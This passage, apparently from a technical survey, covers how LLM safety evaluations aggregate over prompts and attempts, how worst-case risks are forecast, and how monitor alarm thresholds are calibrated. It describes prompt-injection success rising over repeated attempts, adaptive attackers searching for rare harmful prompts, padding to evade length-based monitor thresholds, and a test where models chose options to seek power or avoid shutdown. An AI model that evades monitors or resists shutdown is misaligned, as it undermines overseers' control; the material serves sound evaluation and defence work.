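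Such a panel's abstention rate is a poor guide to its reliability. The three independent monitors from the start of this section would abstain on 48% of harmful cases and unanimously clear 0.8%. With the correlation of 0.5, they would abstain on only 24% but clear 10.4%.

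## Averages, worst cases and extreme quantiles over prompts and attempts

A safety test of a model produces a table of graded answers, with a row for each prompt and a column for each attempt. Answers to the same prompt can differ between attempts because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. Testers therefore aggregate over both prompts and attempts, and it is often unclear from a single "attack success rate" how they did either.

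For one prompt with elicitation probability $p$ and $k$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure and the chance of a failure every time are

$$1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad p^k.$$

With $p$ at 50% and ten attempts, the at-least-once rate is 99.9% and the every-time rate is 0.1%. The at-least-once rate matters when a single failure is enough to cause harm, for example when an attacker can keep asking and needs dangerous instructions only once. The every-time rate matters when someone depends on the outcome of each attempt. When calculated for correct answers instead of failures, it measures how much users can rely on a model.

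Both formulas assume that attempts are independent. A model that always picks its most likely word gives the same answer each time, so 100 attempts are equivalent to one. In a continuing conversation, earlier refusals stay in the text and can influence later answers.

### Two models whose ranking depends on the rule

Suppose model A fails 1% of the time on every prompt. Model B fails 60% of the time on 1% of prompts and never on the rest.

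| Rule | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over prompts, one attempt each | 1% | 0.6% | B |
| Share of prompts broken within 100 attempts | 63% | 1% | B |
| Share of prompts that fail five times out of five | almost 0 | 0.08% | A |
| Median prompt | 1% | 0% | B |
| 99.9th percentile of prompts | 1% | 60% | A |
| Worst prompt | 1% | 60% | A |

Model B ranks as safer at quantiles up to about the 99th percentile, and model A ranks as safer above that, because only 1% of B's prompts are unsafe. The relevant ranking depends on who sends the prompts. An attacker with one fixed request and 100 attempts would usually succeed against A and almost never against B. But an attacker who finds or copies one of B's unsafe prompts succeeds 60% of the time on the first try.

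A report of success "within 100 attempts" also has to state whether the prompt changed between attempts. One hundred attempts at one random prompt break model B 1% of the time, while one attempt at each of 100 random prompts breaks it 45% of the time. For model A, both figures are 63%. When a tester draws $n$ prompts at random and tries each once, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-\bar p)^n,$$

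where $\bar p$ is the average elicitation probability. It makes no difference how the failures are distributed over the prompts.

For repeated attempts at the same prompt, the distribution across prompts matters, and putting the average into the formula gives the wrong answer. For Model B's average of 0.6%, the formula gives 45% of prompts broken after 100 attempts, but the actual figure is 1%. Whenever success rates differ between prompts, using the average overstates the at-least-once rate and understates the every-time rate.

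A test with one attempt per prompt can't distinguish two models with the same average, however differently they fail. Repeated attempts reveal the difference, but only if the test includes the prompts model B fails on. A random set of 100 prompts includes none of them 37% of the time, and then model B won't fail no matter how many attempts are made.

### What repeated attempts reveal

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much the number of attempts changes the results for real models. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any special attack wording and used another model to grade the answers. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer when the model chose its most likely words, and the share that produced at least one harmful answer across 10,000 random samples.

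| Model | Most likely answer | At least one of 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request was sampled a few times, but to more requests when each was sampled over 1,000 times.

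The two columns differ in how answers are chosen as well as in the number of attempts. Random sampling produces unlikely words that the most likely answer never contains. Grading errors also accumulate over attempts. Under the maximum rule, one harmful verdict is enough to count a request as broken, so a grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would make 63% of safe requests look broken. The result for Olmo-3-7B limits how large this effect can be. If all of its 17.9% were grading errors, spread evenly over the requests, the error rate would be only about 2 in 100,000. Errors at that rate could not explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, unless its harmless answers are harder to grade.

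Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) applied the every-time rule to the grader, counting an attack as successful only if a judge model answered "harmful" in every one of up to ten verdicts. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered attack success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points but did not change how the attacks ranked. When they removed the randomness from the judge, extra verdicts no longer lowered the rates, so the judge's inconsistency caused the whole drop. Their evaluation set had only ten prompts, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

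One attack's success rate fell from 96% to 80% when an answer had to be judged harmful ten times in a row to count. If every answer had an independent 96% chance of being judged harmful each time, the rate would have fallen to 66%. The smaller drop suggests that the judge's verdicts were consistent for most answers and varied for a few.

Monteuuis and colleagues recommend more than five verdicts for unbiased estimates, but requiring them to be unanimous introduces another bias. A judge that recognises a harmful answer 95% of the time would do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. Taking the majority verdict would remove most of the random errors in both directions.

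### Attempt counts in system cards

Developers publish test results for a new model in a *system card*. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, breaks down prompt injection results by number of attempts, environment and whether extra safeguards are on. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, although that alone doesn't rule out an attack success rate of about 1%.

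The single-attempt rate would have been a poor predictor of the 200-attempt rate. If every attack scenario had a 17.8% chance of success on each attempt, the at-least-once rate would reach 78.6% after about eight attempts and be practically 100% after 200. The actual rate stayed below 80%, which suggests that the scenarios differ greatly, with attacks succeeding almost at once in some and failing on every attempt in about a fifth. This calculation also assumes independent attempts, so it would not apply if the attacker revised the attack between them.

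The 200-attempt figure can also hide an improvement. Suppose attempts in a scenario used to succeed 17.8% of the time, and a new safeguard blocks nine out of ten of those that would have succeeded. The single-attempt rate falls to 1.8%, but the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is still 97%. The safeguard greatly helps an operator who can ban a user after a few suspicious attempts, but does little for one who can't limit attempts.

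A ranking of models needs an attempt count for the same reason. Anthropic's summary of the card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, reports the lowest result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan but doesn't state the number of attempts. It also reports that the model scored between two of its predecessors on tests of coding and computer use.

OpenAI's *deployment simulation* measures something closer to an average over prompts by estimating how common a behaviour is among prompts like those users send. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that the simulation loses resolution when the behaviour is rare. A company that expects billions of prompts therefore needs a way to estimate failures that are too rare to appear in its test prompts.

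### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses the fact that a prompt carries information even when the model answers it safely. If one prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a billion and a second has a probability of one in a thousand, both will probably pass a single-attempt test, but the second is much closer to failing.

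Jones and colleagues define three risks for a deployment with $n$ queries, whose elicitation probabilities are $p_1,\dots,p_n$:

- The *worst-query risk* is the highest of these probabilities, $\max_i p_i$.
- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level $\tau$, such as 50%.
- The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$.

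Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. A million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing, produce at least one failure 63% of the time.

Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk all depend on the upper tail of the elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the value that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds, so that $Q(100)$ is the 99th percentile and $Q(10{,}000)$ the 99.99th. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst-query risk as $Q(n)$. To forecast the behaviour frequency, they find the $n'$ at which $Q(n')=\tau$, which gives a frequency of $1/n'$. For the aggregate risk, they simulate deployments by drawing probabilities from the observed distribution and, above its upper end, from the forecast.

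An evaluation with 1,000 queries can't measure $Q(100{,}000)$ directly, so the method has to extrapolate. It first converts each elicitation probability into a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p).$$

The score has no upper or lower limit, and every value converts back into a valid probability, whereas a straight line through the probabilities themselves could eventually exceed 100%. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has −1.53, 50% has 0.37 and 99% has 4.60.

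Next, let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the maximum of many values approaches one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the type called Gumbel, for which the logarithm of $S$ is close to a straight line in the upper tail:

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b,\qquad a<0.$$

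They fit $a$ and $b$ by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. To forecast the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, they set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve for $\psi$:

$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad Q(n)=e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}.$$

The paper prints the first formula with $\log n-b$, which is a sign error, since it doesn't follow from the line before it.

The straight line has a simple consequence. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $\log Q(n)$ by the same factor. Suppose one evaluation query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast lets it shrink by a third at every further step:

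| One query in | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |
| 10,000,000 | 16% |

The Gumbel tail is an empirical assumption that could be wrong. Jones and colleagues motivate it by analogy with the regular fall in a language model's prediction error as training grows. They also tested a *log-normal* baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores. Under that baseline, the highest score grows roughly with $\sqrt{2\log n}$, as in the earlier calculations for normal token scores. Under the Gumbel assumption it grows with $\log n$, so the Gumbel forecasts for large deployments are higher.

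### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers tested two Claude models and the base models from which Anthropic had developed them. They calculated the probability that the model would give one fixed sentence containing correct information. They chose this over sampling answers to save computation, because it requires only a single pass through the model.

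The tests used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The Gumbel method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal baseline, a factor of about 250. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the baseline did so in 72%. Underestimates are worse for safety than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that will fail.

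When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast misuse risk at 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, so the typical forecast was fairly good. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, which means the other 28% were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

Increasing the evaluation from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the Gumbel method's average error from about 2.0 to 1.3 but barely changed the baseline's. With 100 evaluation queries and 10,000 deployment queries, the two methods were equally inaccurate. The top ten of 100 queries make up a tenth of the sample, which may not be far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold.

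The difference between the methods was much larger for behaviour frequency, where the average error was 0.8 for the Gumbel method and 3.7 for the baseline. A small underestimate of the tail can change the estimated share of queries that cross a fixed level from one in 10,000 to one in a hundred million.

Calculating the probability of one sentence is efficient, but a model can word the same dangerous information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checking for a keyword. Their predictions were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

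That low error isn't comparable with 1.7, because 100 samples are too few to measure a probability much below 1%, which limits how large the errors can be. Sampling also inflates the maximum. If model A from the earlier example answered 10,000 prompts 100 times each, its worst prompt would probably show six or seven failures, even though every prompt has a true failure rate of 1%.

Another set of experiments used 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. On individual questions, the forecasts' average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. These errors rose to 0.19 and 0.28 respectively when no evaluation prompt had made the model prefer the bad option, which is when a forecast is most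 useful.

### Later tests of the forecast

None of these experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and each set of queries came from the same generator. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts from WildChat that its publishers had marked as toxic. They defined risk as the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

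In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast based on 250 evaluation prompts underestimated the worst of 2,050 deployment prompts by 1.8 orders of magnitude, even though the deployment set was only eight times larger. The prompts were split at random, so a change in the type of user cannot explain the error.

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into several parts. One is sampling noise, which tends to make forecasts too high. The method assumes that a fraction $1/(m+1)$ of scores are at least as high as the highest of $m$ sampled scores, but the true fraction is typically smaller, so the fitted line rises too quickly. This may be why Jones and colleagues' method underestimated in fewer than half of cases. Another part comes from the shape of the tail, since the forecast is too low if extreme scores are more common than the straight line implies.

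The most dangerous part comes from a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation happens to miss. If such prompts make up a share $\varepsilon$ of all queries, the chance that an evaluation of $m$ queries contains none while a deployment of $n$ contains at least one is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right].$$

If one prompt in 10,000 is of this kind, this happens 90% of the time with an evaluation set of 1,000 prompts and a deployment of 100,000. The line then describes only the common prompts. Model B is an extreme case because its safe prompts have an elicitation probability of exactly zero, so they provide no information about the others. Real user prompts probably include more distinct kinds than 100,000 queries written from one instruction, which could explain why the method did worse on WildChat.

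Fitting the line better cannot solve this if common prompts carry no information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its risks follow the line. On the WildChat prompts, a version of this training that barely changed the model reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. But forecasts can become more accurate while the model becomes less safe. In a test where a model had to keep a password secret, an early version of the training, without a constraint against raising risk, cut the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

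Angell and colleagues obtained a more favourable result. They replaced the fixed sentence with an estimate of the probability of any harmful answer. Their predictions from 30% of the 7,725 queries were close to the worst-query risk measured in the other 70%. This was an easier test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large, and the queries were 25 rewordings each of 309 requests, so a random split put rewordings of almost every request in both groups.

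*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that more accurate estimates for single queries could also improve the forecast's starting points. But they would not make up for kinds of prompts missing from the evaluation.

### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the assumption

Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Small departures from this assumption can matter a great deal. Suppose two in every 100,000 deployment prompts are of a dangerous kind that is absent from the evaluation distribution. A sample of 1,000 deployment prompts would contain none of them 98% of the time, so comparing the sample with the evaluation set would usually not reveal the problem. Yet a deployment of 100,000 prompts would contain at least one 86% of the time, and that prompt would determine the worst-query risk.

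Schwarzer and Niekum show that a developer can adjust the forecast for a limited shift. If prompts above any given high score are at most $\rho$ times as common in deployment as in evaluation, the developer can forecast for $\rho n$ queries instead of $n$. In the example above, if $\rho = 10$, the forecast for 100,000 queries would come from the row for a million, which raises it from 1.7% to 6.5%.

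An adaptive attacker makes it hard to set any such limit. The method treats queries as independent draws, but this attacker reads each answer, keeps what worked and changes the rest. The attacker may need only a few dozen steps to find a prompt that would turn up once in a billion random queries, and can then send it repeatedly or publish it. Even a very large $\rho$ doesn't help if the attacker invents a kind of prompt that the evaluation never contained. Schwarzer and Niekum measured a mild version of this problem in the password test. When the evaluation contained only the mildest family of prompts and the deployment contained the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

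Rewording a request can greatly change its elicitation probability, even when the rewording isn't designed to make it a more effective attack. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 such rewordings of each request. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated elicitation probability was about one in eight million in the original wording and 28% in the most harmful rewording. The lower estimate is uncertain because it rests on 1,000 samples from a modified model, but the 28% is easy to confirm by sampling. For an attacker who tries all 25 rewordings, the relevant figure is the highest elicitation probability among them.

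Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt, and describe their misuse forecasts as covering attackers who don't. Searching directly for bad prompts addresses attackers who do, and is the basis for ranking defences by the strongest attack against them. But *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* points out that a search shows where and how a model fails without giving the probability that prompts from a stated distribution will cause that failure. A search can also miss the worst prompt, so the highest elicitation probability it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

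## Setting thresholds and estimating tails from limited data

An operator usually wants to limit how many harmless conversations raise an alarm, not how many harmless tokens do, so the threshold should come from the aggregate scores. The operator runs the complete monitor, including any smoothing, on a set of harmless texts, records one score per text and places the threshold near the top of those scores. This requires no formula for the correlation between tokens, because the aggregate scores already reflect it. The texts have to resemble real traffic in length, subject and number of components, and they can't come from the probe's training data.

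### How many harmless texts a threshold needs

Suppose an operator has 1,000 harmless texts and wants a false alarm rate of at most 1%. Setting the threshold at the 11th-highest score gives a rate of 1% on this sample, since ten texts score above it. Because the sample is random, the true false alarm rate at a threshold chosen this way will be above 1% about 58% of the time.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, describes a safer choice. If the $m$ texts are independent draws from the same population as future traffic, the threshold can be the $r$-th highest score, where $r$ is the largest number that satisfies

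$$P\left[\text{Binomial}(m,\alpha)\le r-1\right]\le 5\%.$$

The false alarm rate then stays within the target $\alpha$ with 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the score distribution. For 1,000 texts and a 1% target, $r$ is 5, so only four of the texts may exceed the threshold. The smallest usable sample has $r=1$, which puts the threshold at the highest harmless score:

| Target false alarm rate | Harmless texts needed |
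|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Gao's procedure sets no threshold when it has too few calibration texts. This happened in a test on web-browsing agents, where only 23 independent harmless tasks were available for calibration.

Operators can manage with less data if they accept a weaker guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a monitor that raises an alarm as soon as any step of an answer crosses a fixed threshold. One version, *conformal risk control*, keeps the false alarm rate within the target on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 99 harmless texts and a 5% target, it allows four to raise an alarm, whereas Gao's rule allows one. On mathematics problems, this single threshold flagged wrong answers about halfway through, much earlier than monitors that fit a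 separate statistical model for each step. Those monitors caught more of the wrong answers, however.

General-purpose inequalities can require far more data than necessary. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) derives a guarantee that adds $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$ to the target rate, where $m$ is the number of texts and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. With 1,000 texts and 95% confidence, this adds 4.3 percentage points, so a 1% target becomes a guarantee of 5.3%. Reducing this to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million texts. The inequality allows the same error at every threshold, although a sample estimates small tail probabilities much more precisely than the inequality assumes.

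None of these guarantees holds if the traffic changes. Gao calibrated a monitor on 100 cases in which an agent read a tool result containing an injected instruction. Each case covered ten attempts at one task and counted as a false alarm if any harmless attempt crossed the threshold. The target false alarm rate was 10%, but 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%) were false alarms. Chance alone would produce that many less than 0.2% of the time, so the calibration and test cases must have differed.

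Even when the overall false-positive rate is close to its target, the rates for different data sources can vary widely. The thresholds that Alfano and colleagues set for a 5% target flagged 5.4% of harmless test sessions overall, but 2.5% of synthetic sessions and 6.9% of sessions from deployment. In two collections from outside vendors, the rates were 9.6% and 19.3%, the latter with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points.

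### Long and short texts under one threshold

A threshold on the maximum score that works for short texts will flag most texts that are long enough. Adding long texts to the calibration set corrects the overall false alarm rate, but the false alarms remain unevenly divided between short and long texts.

Suppose 90% of texts have 100 tokens and the rest have 10,000, and token scores are independent and standard normal. A threshold of 4.27 on the maximum gives an overall false alarm rate of 1%. The table compares this single threshold with separate thresholds of 3.72 for short texts and 4.75 for long ones.

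| | One threshold | Thresholds by length |
|---|---|---|
| Short harmless texts flagged | 0.1% | 1% |
| Long harmless texts flagged | 9.1% | 1% |
| Short texts caught, one token shifted by 5 | 77% | 90% |
| Long texts caught, one token shifted by 5 | 79% | 60% |

With one threshold, the 10% of texts that are long cause about 90% of the false alarms. Setting a separate threshold for each length group equalises the false-alarm rates, but each group then needs its own harmless data. Five groups with a 1% target would need at least 1,495 texts in total. Alfano and colleagues divided their harmless coding sessions into six length groups. The smallest had 339 sessions, which would be enough for a 1% target but not for 0.1%.

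Using separate thresholds for different text lengths also makes it easier to evade detection by padding. An attacker who adds 9,900 harmless tokens to a short request lowers the chance of detection from 90% to 60%. Padding can't lower the maximum score, so it doesn't help the attacker when one threshold applies to all lengths. An operator who expects such attacks may therefore prefer a single threshold, even though it causes more false alarms on long texts.

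**Ranks and p-values.** Another remedy is to replace each raw score $s$ by its rank among $m$ harmless texts of similar length, written as a p-value:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\ge s\}}{m+1}.$$

A p-value of 1% is equally unusual at every length, so the same p-value threshold works for all lengths. For a single monitor, this is equivalent to setting a separate score threshold for each length. P-values are more useful when monitors with different score scales share an alarm budget. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) uses them this way for a mix of anomaly detectors, because a p-value threshold limits the alert rate whatever the score distribution. If the detectors still raise too many alerts on average, their model of normal data is wrong.

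Ranks also discard information at the top of the scale. With 99 harmless texts, the smallest possible p-value is 1%, and a score just above all of theirs gets the same p-value as one ten times higher.

A formula can set the threshold without data for every length, but only if its assumptions about the tail hold. *BitFlipScope* (2025), a method for finding model layers damaged by memory errors, derives a threshold of $\sqrt{2\ln(L/\alpha)}$ for the maximum over $L$ layers. At a 1% false alarm rate, this gives 3.9 for 20 layers and 4.3 for 100. In practice, the paper typically recommends thresholds of 6 to 8, so the formula is more useful for showing how slowly the threshold grows with $L$ than for choosing its value.

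### Extending the tail with a Pareto fit

When the target is too low for the available data, an operator can fit a curve to the highest harmless scores and extend it. Extreme value theory provides the curve. For a wide range of score distributions, the excess over a high starting point $u$ approximately follows a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

$$P(S-u>y\mid S>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

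The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape $\xi$ sets how quickly large excesses become rare. A positive shape means a heavy tail, zero means exponential decay and a negative shape means that scores have an upper limit. If a share $p_u$ of harmless texts scores above $u$, the threshold for a false alarm rate $\alpha$ is

$$T=u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\alpha}{p_u}\right)^{-\xi}-1\right].$$

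*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) uses a typical method. It fits a tail distribution to the top 2% of calibration scores, requires at least 30 scores in that tail, and sets a threshold that 1% of scores should exceed. Getting 30 scores in the top 2% takes 1,500 calibration scores. About 15 of those would lie above the 1% threshold, so a plain empirical quantile would do nearly as well.

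The fit matters more for rarer alarms, where it is also less reliable. Suppose $u$ is 3, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 2% of harmless texts score above $u$:

| Shape $\xi$ | Threshold for 1% | Threshold for 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.32 | 4.63 |
| 0 | 3.35 | 5.65 |
| 0.2 | 3.37 | 7.71 |

With 30 excesses, the standard error of a shape estimate near zero is about 0.18, so it would be hard to tell from the data which of these rows applies. A real fit would also adjust $\sigma$, which would offset part of the difference, but the threshold for 0.01% would remain very uncertain.

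Direct evidence at such low rates is scarce. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that a Pareto fit can in principle reach false alarm rates below 1/n, where n is the number of calibration scores, but it evaluates calibration only at 1% and 0.1%. The fit can also fail, as it did for some of the detectors compared in *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024). A Pareto fit also does not remove the effect of length, because a curve fitted to a mixture of lengths describes only that mixture.

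### What a small sample can't show

The same limits apply to estimates of how often a model fails. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $m$ independent trials is $(1-p)^m$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the *rule of three*:

$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/m}\approx\frac{3}{m}.$$

With 95% confidence, a thousand trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. Ten rewordings of each of 100 requests provide less evidence than 1,000 unrelated requests, because a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the others.

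A tester would need about three million failure-free trials to support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that for any maximum test size, there is a harm rate below which finding no harm is not informative evidence of safety, however diverse the prompts. The measured harm rate depends on the grading, so a stricter judge that also counts borderline answers may raise the rate for a category of harm enough to make the test informative.

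Another approach is to predict how many answers a user could sample before one is unsafe. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) estimates a lower bound on this number for each prompt. The statistical guarantee accounts for prompts on which testers never saw a failure, and an operator can use the bound to set usage limits.

A sample of 100 prompts has only a 9.5% chance of containing any prompt from the worst 0.1%, so about nine times in ten its highest score is below the true 99.9th percentile. Any estimate of that percentile from 100 prompts therefore depends mainly on a model of the tail, such as a Pareto fit or the Gumbel forecast that Jones and colleagues used.

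When the sample is large enough, sorted scores give a confidence interval for a quantile without any such model. For any continuous score distribution, the number of scores above the true $q$-quantile follows a binomial distribution with probability $1-q$. Among 1,000 scores, between 5 and 17 lie above the true 99th percentile about 96% of the time. The 18th-highest and 5th-highest scores therefore form a 96% confidence interval for that percentile. With 100 scores, the highest falls below the true 99th percentile 37% of the time, so no observed score can serve as a 95% upper limit.

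Researchers often estimate uncertainty by *bootstrapping*: they draw many new samples, with replacement, from the observed data and recalculate the statistic for each one. This works for many averages but fails for the maximum. About 63% of the new samples contain the observed maximum and so give exactly that value, and none can give a higher one. For example, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true upper limit is 1, but the bootstrap interval always ends below it.

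The bootstrap fails in the same way when a test finds no failures. In a test by Alfano and colleagues, three language-model monitors at their stricter setting flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, so every bootstrap sample also contained no alarms and the standard error was zero. They therefore also report an upper bound of 0.12% on the false-alarm rate, calculated with another method. The rule of three gives 0.09%, which is slightly lower because it is one-sided.

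### The mean of the worst cases

A quantile leaves out how bad the cases beyond it are. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which Rockafellar and Uryasev developed for financial losses, averages those cases. At level $\beta$ it is the mean of the worst $1-\beta$ share:

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta=\frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^1 Q_p\,dp.$$

For a sample of $n$ values in which $k=(1-\beta)n$ is a whole number, this is the top-$k$ mean. Suppose testers grade 100 answers from each of two chatbots for harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the six worst grades for each.

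| Chatbot | Six worst grades | 95th percentile | CVaR at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| D | 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.68 |

The 95th percentile is the sixth-worst grade, so it doesn't distinguish the two. For this reason, Chen, Shen and colleagues prefer CVaR in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025).

The same sensitivity makes CVaR vulnerable to grading errors. If a grader mistakenly gives one of C's harmless answers a 1.0, C's CVaR rises from 0.20 to 0.36, while its 95th percentile stays at 0.2. CVaR also adds little to the failure rate when grades are only "harmful" or "harmless". If 1% of answers are harmful, the CVaR at 95% is 0.2, which is the failure rate divided by 5%.

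### Guarantees for quantiles and CVaR

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for bounding the mean, any quantile and CVaR from the same sample. The method sorts the observed losses (scores that are higher for worse outcomes) and calculates a lower confidence limit on the share of the population at or below each one. Together, these limits give an upper bound on the whole quantile curve, and averaging the relevant part of that bound gives a guarantee for the chosen measure. The guarantees hold simultaneously, so an auditor can ask for a different measure afterwards without invalidating them.

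The tail guarantees can still be loose. In an experiment on recognising objects in photographs, the best method guaranteed a CVaR of at most 0.419, while the CVaR on test data was 0.207. For the mean, the best guarantee was 0.055 and the test value was 0.048. A bound based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which allows equal error at every quantile, guaranteed only that CVaR was below 0.971.

The method assumes that the validation cases are independent draws from the population the system will face. A useful upper bound on CVaR also requires a known maximum loss, because the sample can't show how bad unseen cases are. Suppose 1,000 prompts all receive a harm score of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the population could still score 1. That would be 30% of the worst 1%, so a valid 95% upper bound on CVaR at the 99% level must be at least about 0.3.

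*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill et al., 2023) applied the method to choosing a chatbot's system prompt. It tested 20 candidates on 3,500 user queries and required, with 95% confidence, that at least 92.5% of answers have a toxicity score of at most 0.05. On separate test data, the candidate with the highest average helpfulness broke this limit, while the most helpful candidate that had passed the check stayed within it. The requirement does not limit how toxic the other 7.5% of answers can be.

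Zollo and colleagues also extended the method to new kinds of queries by giving more weight to validation queries that resemble them. This assumes that a given query has the same score distribution in both settings. When they moved from ordinary to deliberately harmful queries, the bound on median toxicity without reweighting was 0.00078, slightly below the measured 0.00083. The reweighted bound of 0.01541 held but was about 19 times the measured value, and tails are much harder to bound than medians.

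In 2025, Chen and colleagues aimed for tighter guarantees with a system that samples several answers to a prompt and rejects those whose automatic toxicity score exceeds a cutoff. They choose the cutoff so that the CVaR of human toxicity ratings stays below a limit. They estimate CVaR directly, rather than bounding the whole quantile curve, and add a margin based on the normal distribution. In their experiments, which used a second classifier in place of human raters, this method kept the risk within the limit and rejected fewer answers than the older bounds did.

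The normal approximation becomes exact only as the sample grows without limit. Shi, Xi and colleagues tested it with 200 calibration cases in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026), and it kept CVaR within the limit in only about 84% of trials, which they count as a failure. Their own method uses the 200 calibration losses to divide the loss scale into 201 bins. If future losses come from the same distribution and there are no ties, every possible set of bin counts for a given number of future losses is equally likely. The method draws many of these sets at random, rounds each future loss up to the top of its bin, calculates the risk for each set and takes a high quantile of the results.

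This kept the risk within the limit in 90% to 96% of trials. On the photographs, CVaR was 0.08 from its target on average, compared with 0.33 for the best bound of Snell and colleagues. The tests covered image and text classification, not chatbot failures.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes the model instead of selecting a prompt. The model takes the desired level of tail risk as an input, so an operator can make it more cautious without retraining.

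### Choosing the rule before the test

Guarantees also weaken when researchers try several aggregation rules and report the best. Suppose a researcher compares ten rules on 100 harmful texts, and every rule has a true recall of 50%. Each measured recall has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the measurement errors were independent, the best rule would appear to have a recall of about 58%. The errors are correlated when the rules are tested on the same texts, which reduces the bias, but with a correlation of 0.8 the best rule would still appear to have a recall of about 53%.

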